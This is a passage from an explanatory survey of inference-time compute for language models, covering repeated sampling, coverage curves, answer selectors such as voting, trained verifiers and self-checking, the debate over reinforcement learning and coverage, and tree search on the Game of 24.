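The SWE-bench result drew the most attention because the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The comparison favors repeated sampling, since the 43% system submitted one fix per issue, while reaching 56% requires running the grading tests on all 250 fixes and keeping one that passes. The advantage over single attempts also shrank quickly. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), a thesis that extends the study, gives the best single-attempt score as 55%.

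### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues describe the growth of coverage with a two-parameter curve,

coverage ≈ exp(a · n^b)

where n is the number of samples and a and b are negative. (The previous section derived this power law from the spread in difficulty.) For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown gives a = −1.33 and b = −0.43. The curve then starts at 26% for one sample and reaches 83% at 100 and 97.5% at 10,000, close to the measured 82.9% and 98.44%.

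On CodeContests the same model has a = −3.88 and b = −0.11, which gives coverage of 2% with one sample and 24% with 10,000. If that curve held beyond 10,000 samples, reaching 50% would take several million. The benefit of more sampling can therefore vary greatly between tasks, even for the same model.

Coverage curves for models from one family have similar shapes on a logarithmic sample axis but are shifted sideways. Raising coverage from 20% to 40%, for example, takes roughly the same multiple of samples for a small model as for a large one, although the small model needs many more samples to reach 20%. The fit isn't universal, and it is visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

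### Coverage climbs while delivered accuracy stalls

In the second half of the study, the team tested how many of these correct samples a system could find without the answer key. They reused the 10,000 Llama samples on the two sets of word problems and tried three ways to choose an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores.

On 128 MATH problems, increasing the 8B model's samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, which means about 20 more problems had at least one correct sample. The selector that improved most over that range went from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more correct answer. The share of covered problems it answered correctly fell from 49% to 42%.

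Theory predicts this for the vote, since a rare correct answer can't become the most common one. The result for the reward model is less general, because the team tested only one, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Results might have kept improving for longer with a better scorer, but a coverage curve doesn't show whether one exists for the task.

Selection worked much better in a system Brown later built to fix software issues. The system generated 10 candidate fixes per issue, along with its own tests, and a model then chose among the fixes that passed the most tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues that people had checked were solvable, coverage was 69.8% and delivered accuracy was 57.4%, a conversion of 82%. Adding fixes from four leading systems raised coverage to 80.8% and delivered accuracy to 66.2%. These pools were small and came from strong models, so the selector rarely had to find one good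 fix among thousands.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When only final answers are checked, a lucky guess gets full credit, and drawing thousands of samples makes a lucky guess more likely. Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards and is unlikely to have solved 57% of a set of competition problems by reasoning. The whole Pythia family scored zero on CodeContests, where a guess almost never passes the tests. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code, which may also be true.

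They checked the working behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from the 8B Llama model by hand, and over 90% of it was valid. Brown extended the check to MATH, with a less comfortable result:

| Share of the model's samples that are correct | Valid working, 8B model | Valid working, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.1% | 5 of 17 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.1–1% | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 1–10% | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
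| 10–50% | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| over 50% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time, only a third of the inspected correct answers had valid reasoning. Coverage rises at large budgets because of these problems.

Coverage needs only one good sample per problem, so the hand checks don't show that two thirds of the late gains are fake. If a problem has ten correct answers and each independently has a one-in-three chance of valid working, the chance that at least one is valid is 98%. Requiring valid working would then mostly shift the curve to the right, because each problem would need about three times as many samples. The exceptions are problems with only one or two correct answers in the whole batch, and problems on which every correct answer is a guess. The hand checks are too small to show how common the second kind is.

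### Faulty tests and problems never solved

Programs are harder to guess, but test suites can be wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could pass a fix on one run and fail the same fix on another. Two issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a fix that doesn't sort the items passes only when they happen to come out in the expected order. Removing all the affected issues left the results about the same.

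Wrongly accepted answers inflate scores most when many samples are drawn. If a test suite passes 0.1% of wrong programs, a model that never writes a correct one still has a 63% chance of being credited with solving the problem after 1,000 samples.

Test suites can also reject correct programs. On 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems with Python reference solutions, the tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. If one correct program in five produces the expected output, the problem takes five times as many samples, but the model can still solve it.

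An error in an answer key can make a problem look impossible. The only GSM8K problem that the 70B model failed in all 10,000 samples had a wrong answer in the key. Failures are harder to interpret when the key is correct. After 10,000 failed samples on a problem, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on it is below about 0.03%. The rate might be zero, or the next 10,000 samples might contain a solution.

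### Predicting coverage from fewer samples

Since drawing 10,000 samples per problem takes a lot of compute, several researchers have tried to predict coverage at large budgets from small ones. The obvious method, estimating each problem's success rate and applying the exact formula, fails on the problems that matter most, because a problem with no successes gets an estimate of zero and the formula then predicts that the model will never solve it. Brown tried mixtures of a few difficulty levels instead, and the resulting predictions of coverage at 10,000 samples were off by 22.61% on average. He also used 1,000 samples per problem to estimate coverage at budgets of up to 100, and fitted the two-parameter curve to those estimates. Its predictions had an average error of 2.53% without formal proofs and 3.84% with them. For the 8B Llama model on formal proofs, the prediction was off by 19 percentage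 points.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to fitting lines to coverage curves at all. Regression assumes independent data points with equal noise, but the points on a coverage curve all come from the same samples, and their noise varies with the budget. For a single partly solved problem, the estimated coverage at one budget determines the estimate at every other. The line can also fit the wrong trend, because a term that dominates the miss rate at small budgets can hide a slower-falling term that dominates later.

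Their alternative models the raw counts of successes and attempts. It assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution, finds the Beta distribution that makes the observed counts most likely, and computes coverage from it. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts, because more samples on a problem that the model solves half the time would do little to improve estimates of coverage at large budgets.

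They tested the method on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. With only 10,000 samples in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, it tracked the true curves more closely than the two older methods. Schaeffer and colleagues' fit predicted too little coverage for large numbers of attempts, while the regression sometimes predicted more than 100%. But the regression, as Kazdan and colleagues describe it, fits a power law to coverage itself. The curve Brown and colleagues used can't exceed 100%, so the comparison is weaker evidence against that curve.

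No fitting method fully resolves how to treat problems that no sample has solved. Kazdan and colleagues construct an example in which the model solves half the problems 30% of the time and can never solve the other half, so coverage can't exceed 50%. With samples spread evenly, their estimator couldn't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones and predicted too much coverage. Concentrating samples on the unsolved half corrected this much sooner. But a problem with a 1% success rate still has a 37% chance of producing no success in 100 tries, and it is almost certain to be solved within 1,000. As with Schaeffer and colleagues' fit, the prediction for such problems depends on the assumed distribution. Kazdan and colleagues add that AI companies would need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond the 10,000 attempts they could check.

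### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

Coverage has also become the main evidence in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) enables a model to solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts. In RLVR, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. This raises accuracy on a single attempt.

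Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They drew 128 to 1,024 samples per problem on six mathematics benchmarks, with identical prompts and settings. The trained models solved more problems when few samples were counted, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 samples. Results on code and visual problems were similar.

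An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Training then raises average coverage from 15.5% to 40% with one sample, but lowers it from 96% to 61% with 256 samples. The trained model can still solve the second problem, but it needs about ten times as many samples as the base model.

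In a controlled experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and a 500-problem version of MATH.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
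| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the last row, training had nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH and lowered coverage at 256 samples by about five points. But the paper's statement that base models consistently outperform trained models at large budgets is too strong. After 150 steps, the trained model was still ahead on MATH500. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 samples, and three also beat it on the Omni-MATH test problems, by less than one point.

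Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published excerpt of the programming results, the trained model failed on four problems that the base model solved and solved one that the base model did not. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole coverage curve, so coverage can detect when training enables a model to solve more problems.

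Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that coverage gives base models credit for guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even uniformly random guessing would cover 64% of such problems in 1,024 tries. They therefore counted a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. Under this rule, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model at every budget up to 1,024 samples.

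Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. This is good evidence that the base model's successes aren't all luck, but so few AIME problems can't show which model is able to solve more. The automated judge covers far more samples but makes its own errors, and one wrongly approved solution is enough to count a problem as solved.

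Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the correct answer 90% of the time and invalid reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of samples use valid reasoning. The average reward is 0.41. Samples with valid reasoning average 0.49 above that, and the others 0.21 below it. The training method, GRPO, reinforces samples that beat the average for their question, so valid reasoning becomes more common. The proof requires each group of samples to contain both right and wrong answers. If every sample fails, all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. The theorem is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim that training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it can already find.

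Another reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues cite Liu and co-workers, who suggested that earlier experiments covered a single domain and stopped before real exploration began, though Liu's group also saw some loss of coverage. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Chen and co-workers that found statistically significant coverage gains up to 1,024 samples, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. The programming result is harder for Yue and colleagues to explain, because guessing hardly helps on those problems. Yue and colleagues found that longer training lowered coverage in their own controlled experiment, but they tested only one domain and trained for at most 450 steps. They left open whether much larger training runs could overtake the base model.

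For someone who needs an answer, the base model's lead at large budgets is useful only if a checker can find the correct sample.

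## Experiments that must choose one answer

Researchers have tested selectors that pick a single answer from many samples by counting how often each answer appears, scoring the answers with a trained model, running them against tests, or prompting the language model itself to judge them.

### Majority voting

The 2022 paper on self-consistency showed that a vote over many reasoning paths from Google's PaLM-540B was more accurate than a single reasoned answer. Voting needs no training or second model, and large developers soon adopted it. Google's reported score for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, came from a vote over 32 samples.

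Chen and colleagues tested how long accuracy keeps improving as votes are added, using GPT-3.5 and four sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, AVERITEC, has 500 factual claims that the model must classify as supported, refuted, contested or lacking evidence. As the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000, accuracy on these claims rose at first and then fell. On one claim, the model gave the correct label in 34% of its samples and the same wrong label in 56%, so a large vote is almost never right. Accuracy rose steadily with more votes on questions where the model's most common answer was correct and fell steadily on the others, as the theory of voting predicts.

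Accuracy can also fall and then rise as votes are added. This happened on high-school physics questions when the model first judged each answer and only the answers it accepted could vote. A similar curve arises if each question has two possible answers and a sample is correct with probability 0.65 on 40% of the questions and 0.10 on the rest. Accuracy is then 32.0% with one vote, 30.4% with three and 31.1% with five, and it approaches 40% as more votes are added. A developer who compared only one vote with three would wrongly conclude that voting lowers accuracy on these questions.

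A wrong answer can easily get the most votes when there are only four options. In mathematics with open-ended answers, wrong answers vary more, and accuracy usually plateaus as samples are added. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, report that on 15 problems from the AIME 2024 competition, a vote over 10,000 samples from Gemini 1.5 Pro was exactly as accurate as a vote over 50.

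### Scores from a trained model

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created the GSM8K problems to test a different selector, a trained verifier. They trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to solve the problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a separate verifier of the same size to predict the label. On each test problem, the first model generated 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

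With this selector, the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model answering once, which the team equates to a 30-fold increase in model size. But at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a hundred solutions from the small model take about 3.4 times as much compute as one solution of the same length from the large model, and having the verifier read them all roughly doubles that.

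Accuracy improved as the number of candidates grew to 400, then began to fall. Extra candidates can't reduce coverage, so the verifier must have been choosing worse. The team thinks a wide enough search eventually finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. Their other results suggest that the verifier was easy to fool. A small verifier still worked well with a large solver, which led them to suspect that it relied on coarse cues instead of properly checking the working. Its training labels also counted flawed reasoning as correct whenever the final answer was right.

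Taking a majority vote among several of the top-ranked solutions helped, probably because one unusual score can't decide the result alone. The best number of solutions to include was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies this decline under more controlled conditions. In its experiments, a "gold-standard" reward model takes the place of human raters and supplies the labels for training other reward models, the proxies. The researchers select answers by their proxy score and record how the gold score changes. For best-of-n, the gold score follows a curve with two fitted coefficients:

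gain in gold score = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further selection lowers it. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β.

The peak is very flat as a function of the number of samples, n, because d grows only as the square root of the logarithm of n. Suppose the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 samples. Ten samples then achieve 83% of the maximum gain, 1,000 achieve 95%, and 10,000 achieve 81%. Drawing too many samples does little harm in this example, but 10,000 samples take a thousand times as much computation as 10 and give no better result.

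Both coefficients vary smoothly with the size of the proxy, so experiments on a few proxies can predict how others will behave. Larger language models gained less from selection than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence. Using a larger language model therefore doesn't make it safer to optimize harder against a given reward model. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain, although the proxy and gold scores were related in much the same way under both methods.

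More training data for the reward model raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers and scored 8,192 responses to each prompt. The largest gold gain each proxy achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 60,000 comparisons to 600,000 adds about a fifth less than going from 600 to 6,000. The paper also found that gold scores on some prompts departed from a normal distribution, especially in the tails, so calculations that assume normality are least reliable where selection is most extreme.

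Neither study can detect an error that the gold model shares with its proxies. People might therefore see answers getting worse earlier than these curves suggest.

### Test suites

In programming, a selector can run the candidates against tests. Stroebl and colleagues measured how much incomplete tests limit the benefit. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. They treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth, so a false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command family.

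The lower a model's accuracy on a single attempt, the smaller the share of its accepted programs that were correct, and the relationship was nearly linear. For many of the weaker models, this share was below GPT-4o's accuracy on one attempt, so they couldn't match GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. That may be true, but the ceiling formula predicts the same pattern even if wrong programs from every model pass the tests at the same rate, because a weaker model submits more wrong programs for each right one. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would probably narrow the gap.

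The team read ten of the false positives. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. False positives also tended to be harder to read than correct programs and to follow the prompt's naming and layout rules less closely.

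To find the best number of attempts, the team gave a correct program 1 point, subtracted a fixed penalty for a false positive, and gave 0 points if nothing passed. The score did not count computation. With a penalty of 4 points, returning a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. At that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try. Most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model, so programs accepted after several failures were less likely to be right.

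The best number of attempts was often below ten, but it depended on the model and the penalty. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false positives rose sharply with more attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, and with a low penalty the best number of attempts was much higher. The team couldn't explain the difference. They also assumed that their human-written tests never reject a correct program. A deployed system would often have to rely on model-written tests, which can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

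### Models that judge their own answers

Many questions come with no tests, so a system may have to ask the language model which answer is right. In the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and then checked each solution up to 50 times. For each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and gave a verdict of right or wrong. A solution's score was its average verdict, and the system chose the solution with the highest score unless the top scores were within 5% of each other and the answers differed. In that case, the model compared the leading solutions in pairs, 100 times per pair.

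| Selector | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one sample | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 samples | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 samples | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-checking over 200 samples | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Self-checking used far more compute than voting, since 200 solutions with 50 checks each require more than 10,000 calls. But voting on the AIME problems gained nothing between 50 and 10,000 samples, so extra compute wouldn't have helped voting there. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions ended in the wrong answer, 1, and only one ended in the correct answer, 601, so voting would choose 1. The checks gave the correct solution a score of 98%, compared with 36% for the solutions ending in 1.

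The claim that search lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro above OpenAI's o1-preview is less secure. Each number in the table comes from a single run, and the comparison uses published scores for o1-preview. On LiveBench Reasoning, the published score is 95 of 140, or about 68%, just below the 69% that Gemini achieved with search. But when the team ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 77%. On AIME, their o1-preview run scored lower than the published figure.

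Brown and colleagues found that selectors converted a smaller share of covered problems as the number of samples grew. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend. They held the number of checks per solution constant and looked only at questions that had at least one correct candidate but that voting got wrong. Accuracy on these questions rose with the number of solutions. They attribute this to correct solutions varying in quality, so that a larger pool is more likely to contain one rigorous enough to pass nearly every check. This is plausible for a judge that examines the reasoning, but the experiment stopped at 200 samples, and the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained also improved up to a few hundred samples before it declined.

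The checking method mattered a great deal. Without the pairwise comparisons, self-checking solved 457 of the MATH problems, three fewer than voting. The rewriting step made individual verdicts more accurate. On a small set of AIME solutions, the checker accepted 7% of the wrong ones with rewriting and 12% without it.

Without such guidance, models judged solutions poorly. The team collected difficult cases left over from their search and gave other models little more than a description of the task. GPT-4o recognized 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 22.5%. Shown one right and one wrong solution, GPT-4o picked the right one only 43% of the time, worse than chance. The reasoning model o1-preview did much better, recognizing 69% of the wrong solutions and picking the right one from a pair 84.5% of the time. These cases are harder than average because Gemini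 had struggled with them, and all the models are now old. But in a small development trial in 2026, Yang and colleagues still saw models accept a wrong solution in 7 of 15 usable self-checks.

Checking at this scale is also expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure uses about 130 million output tokens per question, which cost $650 at the time. A preliminary round that discards weak solutions reduces this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduces it to $12. With Flash, however, the procedure lost much of its advantage over voting. It solved 456 MATH problems, compared with 460 for voting, and only one more LiveBench Math question than voting did.

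Checking only the claims on which an answer depends takes less compute. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, describes a method in which the model lists five decisive claims with each solution. In a second call, the same model receives only the question and the claims, and tries to refute the claims. Each solution's vote then has a weight of s⁵, where s is the share of its claims that survive. If five solutions agree on a wrong answer and each has one refuted claim, their votes count for 0.33 each, or about 1.6 in total. Three correct solutions with no refuted claims have a total of 3, so the correct answer wins.

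The researchers compared 32 solutions and 32 checks with a plain vote over 64 solutions, so both methods used 64 calls. On the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, checking raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.8%, with 33% more tokens. On CMIMC 2025, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 77.5% to 82.2%, with 37% fewer tokens. The stronger Qwen3.5-27B gained at most 2.6 points on any of the four test sets. Self-checking can therefore beat voting with the same number of calls, but it still misses most of the correct answers that the vote overlooks. On GPT-OSS-20B, when a correct solution was present but the plain vote chose a wrong answer, the weights reversed the result in about 37% of cases. The competitions have only a few dozen problems each, so a gain of five points can amount to two problems.

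### One set of candidates, several selectors

These studies used different models, questions and budgets, which makes their selectors hard to compare. To address this, Yang and colleagues published the SELF-POT benchmark in October 2026. It has 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems from the contest site AtCoder, 160 workflows in AppWorld (a simulation of everyday apps) and 30 tasks at a computer terminal. The team finalized all 350 tasks before any model attempted them and counted every call toward the budget, including calls that only selected or criticized an answer. They tested five low-cost reasoning models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5.

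In one protocol, a model wrote three candidates, then read all three and named the best. On programming, this produced 376 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 419 for a single attempt. The team then applied other selection rules to the saved candidates. One rule kept the model's choice but returned the first non-empty program whenever the model failed to name a usable one. Another ignored the model's choice and returned the program that passed the most public examples, the sample inputs and outputs printed with each problem.

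| Model (100 problems each) | One attempt | Covered by three candidates | Judge | Judge with fallback | Public examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 83 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 88 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 94 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 93 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| Total | 419 | 457 | 376 | 437 | 453 |

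The judge's system failed to submit a correct program on 81 problems for which one existed, mostly because it made no valid choice. This happened on 64 of them, for example because the selection stage never produced a usable verdict. On the other 17, the system chose a wrong candidate, in one case an empty one. Every recorded candidate was correct on 359 problems, so any choice would have worked, yet the judge's system submitted a correct program on only 315 of them. The fallback recovered all 44 of the missed problems and 17 others without extra compute.

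Selecting with public examples recovered another 16 correct submissions, all on the 98 problems with both right and wrong candidates, where the selector's choice matters. The original judge system solved 61 of these problems, the fallback raised this to 78, and public examples solved 94. Overall, public examples beat the judge by 77 correct submissions, of which 61 can be attributed to better output handling and 16 to better choices. Dropping the judge also cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model.

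Incomplete tests did much better here than the results of Stroebl and colleagues might suggest. One reason is that these models usually write correct programs, so the examples had few wrong ones to filter out. The examples also never rejected a program that passed the hidden tests. SELF-POT has no penalty for wrong submissions, which favors any rule that always submits something. The fallback added 61 correct submissions and at most 17 wrong ones, so it would still be worthwhile if a wrong program did up to about 3.5 times as much harm as a correct one did good.

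Adding a third program helped little. Using public examples to choose between the first two programs gave 448 correct submissions, five fewer than choosing among all three. Consulting the judge to break ties on the examples gave 452. Ties were common, but in most of them all the tied programs were correct.

The mathematics problems have no public examples, and the team compared the judge with a vote over the three answers. It had complete sets of candidates for 292 of the 300 attempts (60 problems for each of five models). The judge with fallback got 186 correct and voting got 182. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +4.1 percentage points, so it is unclear which is better, but voting costs 12% to 21% less. Three answers are too few to test voting well, so the comparison doesn't show how larger votes would perform.

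In mathematics, the losses did come from poor judgment. The candidates included a correct answer in 209 of the 292 sets, and the judge alone selected one in 185 of those. The fallback recovered only one of the other 24. Qwen3-Next had a correct candidate on 38 problems and submitted it on 30. On the other eight, its judge made a valid choice, but the answer it chose was wrong.

The team also tried revision with the two models whose context windows were large enough. Each model criticized its first answer and rewrote it if it found a fault. Across mathematics and programming, the models started with 68 wrong answers and 252 correct ones. Revision turned two wrong answers into correct ones, one by fixing a mistake and one by replacing an answer that had run out of tokens. It also lost two correct answers. The model rewrote one into a wrong answer. For the other, the critique used up its allowance,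 and the system submitted nothing even though it already had a correct program.

### Agent tasks and a stronger model

An agent's actions change its environment, so a system can't always discard a bad attempt and try again. On the workflow and terminal tasks, each model therefore drafted two or four plans and carried out only the one it chose. On workflows, this lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 with four. DeepSeek Flash improved slightly, from 78 of 160 workflows to 82 with two plans and 81 with four. With two plans, GPT-OSS failed on 117 of the 160 workflows, and MiniMax on 159, because a stage of the protocol broke down, often by returning no plan or a malformed choice. These results are evidence that the protocol was fragile with these models, but they don't show whether comparing plans would help if every stage worked.

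The evidence against frequent self-review is stronger. When DeepSeek Flash reviewed its progress after every two steps, it completed 55 workflows instead of 78. It completed 11 that it had otherwise failed, but failed 34 that it had otherwise completed. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each configuration ran only once per task, so some of the individual gains and losses are due to chance. Flash completed 3 of 30 terminal tasks with a single attempt, 3 with plan selection, and none with self-review.

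Yang and colleagues also compared the cheap models with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. The table shows the most accurate low-cost configuration for each type of task, with the average cost per task.

| Tasks | Best low-cost result | Cost | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 52, Flash with judge | $0.176 | 57 | $0.103 |
| Programming (100) | 99, Flash with one attempt | $0.013 | 93 | $0.028 |
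| Workflows (160) | 82, Flash with two plans | $0.020 | 148 | $0.097 |
| Terminal (30) | 3, Flash with one attempt | $0.307 | 13 | $1.930 |

Extra inference did not let a cheap model match Opus at a lower price in any of the four areas. On programming, Flash was already cheaper than Opus and at least as accurate with a single attempt. On workflows and terminal tasks, the gap was far too large for the tested protocols to close. Output handling can also greatly affect a comparison between models. Six of the seven programs that Opus got wrong used numpy, a Python library that was missing from the grading environment. With numpy installed, Opus scored 99 on programming.

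The price of Flash changed the conclusion only in mathematics. At the full rate, Opus was cheaper and more accurate than Flash with either selector. At half price, roughly DeepSeek's off-peak rate, voting over three Flash answers solved 50 problems at $0.072 each, and judging solved 52 at $0.088. A buyer who chose Flash over Opus at that price would save between 15% and 30% but get five to seven fewer correct answers out of 60.

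## Experiments on tree search over reasoning steps

Whether tree search beats sampling complete answers depends mostly on how well it scores partial solutions and on whether the budget includes the computation used for scoring.

### Two kinds of search on one puzzle

In the Game of 24, the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once and only basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution takes three steps: 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

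Beam search works through the puzzle one step at a time. Suppose the model proposes four first steps and a step scorer rates each one from 0 to 1.

| First step | Numbers left | Score | Can still reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | 0.8 | no |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | 0.4 | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 0.2 | no |

The scorer's mistake is understandable, since 23 is so close to 24. A search with a breadth of 1 keeps only the top row and can no longer succeed. With a breadth of 2, it also keeps the second row. The model then proposes next steps from both rows, such as 23 − 9 = 14 and 10 − 4 = 6, and the scorer compares all the results. Scoring is now easier, because only two numbers remain and they can be combined in just six ways. The search keeps 4 and 6, and the third step gives 24. This puzzle always ends after three steps,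 but on a mathematics problem the search would stop when its partial solutions had reached final answers or the budget ran out.

A larger breadth protects against scoring errors but takes more computation. If the model proposes eight next steps from each partial solution, a three-step search with a breadth of 5 produces 88 candidates for the scorer to rate (8 at the first step and 40 at each of the next two), compared with 24 at a breadth of 1. At a breadth of 5, each additional step adds another 40 candidates and another chance of dropping the last good partial solution.

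Beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch and repeatedly chooses which one to extend. In each round, it follows the most promising path down the tree, adds one or more next steps, evaluates them, and updates the average value of everything along the path. The values can come from a step scorer or from rollouts, in which the model finishes the solution several times and a program records how often it succeeds. A standard rule, which Hariri and colleagues describe, is to choose the next step with the highest

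average value + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the current partial solution, n is the number of those visits that went on to the step in question, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has tried 10 + 13 = 23 eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and 13 − 9 = 4 twice, with an average of 0.4. With c = 1, the totals are 1.04 and 1.47, so the search goes back to the second step. A bad early score therefore delays MCTS but need not ruin it, as long as the budget lasts.

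### GPT-4 on the Game of 24

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of beam search with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles. One prompt asked the model to propose next steps. Another asked it to rate each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the model rated each result three times.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One reasoned attempt | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 attempts | 9% |
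| At least one of 100 attempts correct | 49% |
| Beam search, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Beam search, breadth 5 | 74% |

A program can check an equation, so a real system could achieve the 49% in the third row. Beam search with a breadth of 5 still did much better. Scoring steps early is very useful when most mistakes happen early, and about 60% of the single attempts had already failed after the first step, which can be as short as "4 + 9".

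The team's comparison of budgets is rough. The team overstated the compute used by the search by counting each partial solution in the tree as a complete attempt, but understated it by leaving out the calls that rated the candidates.

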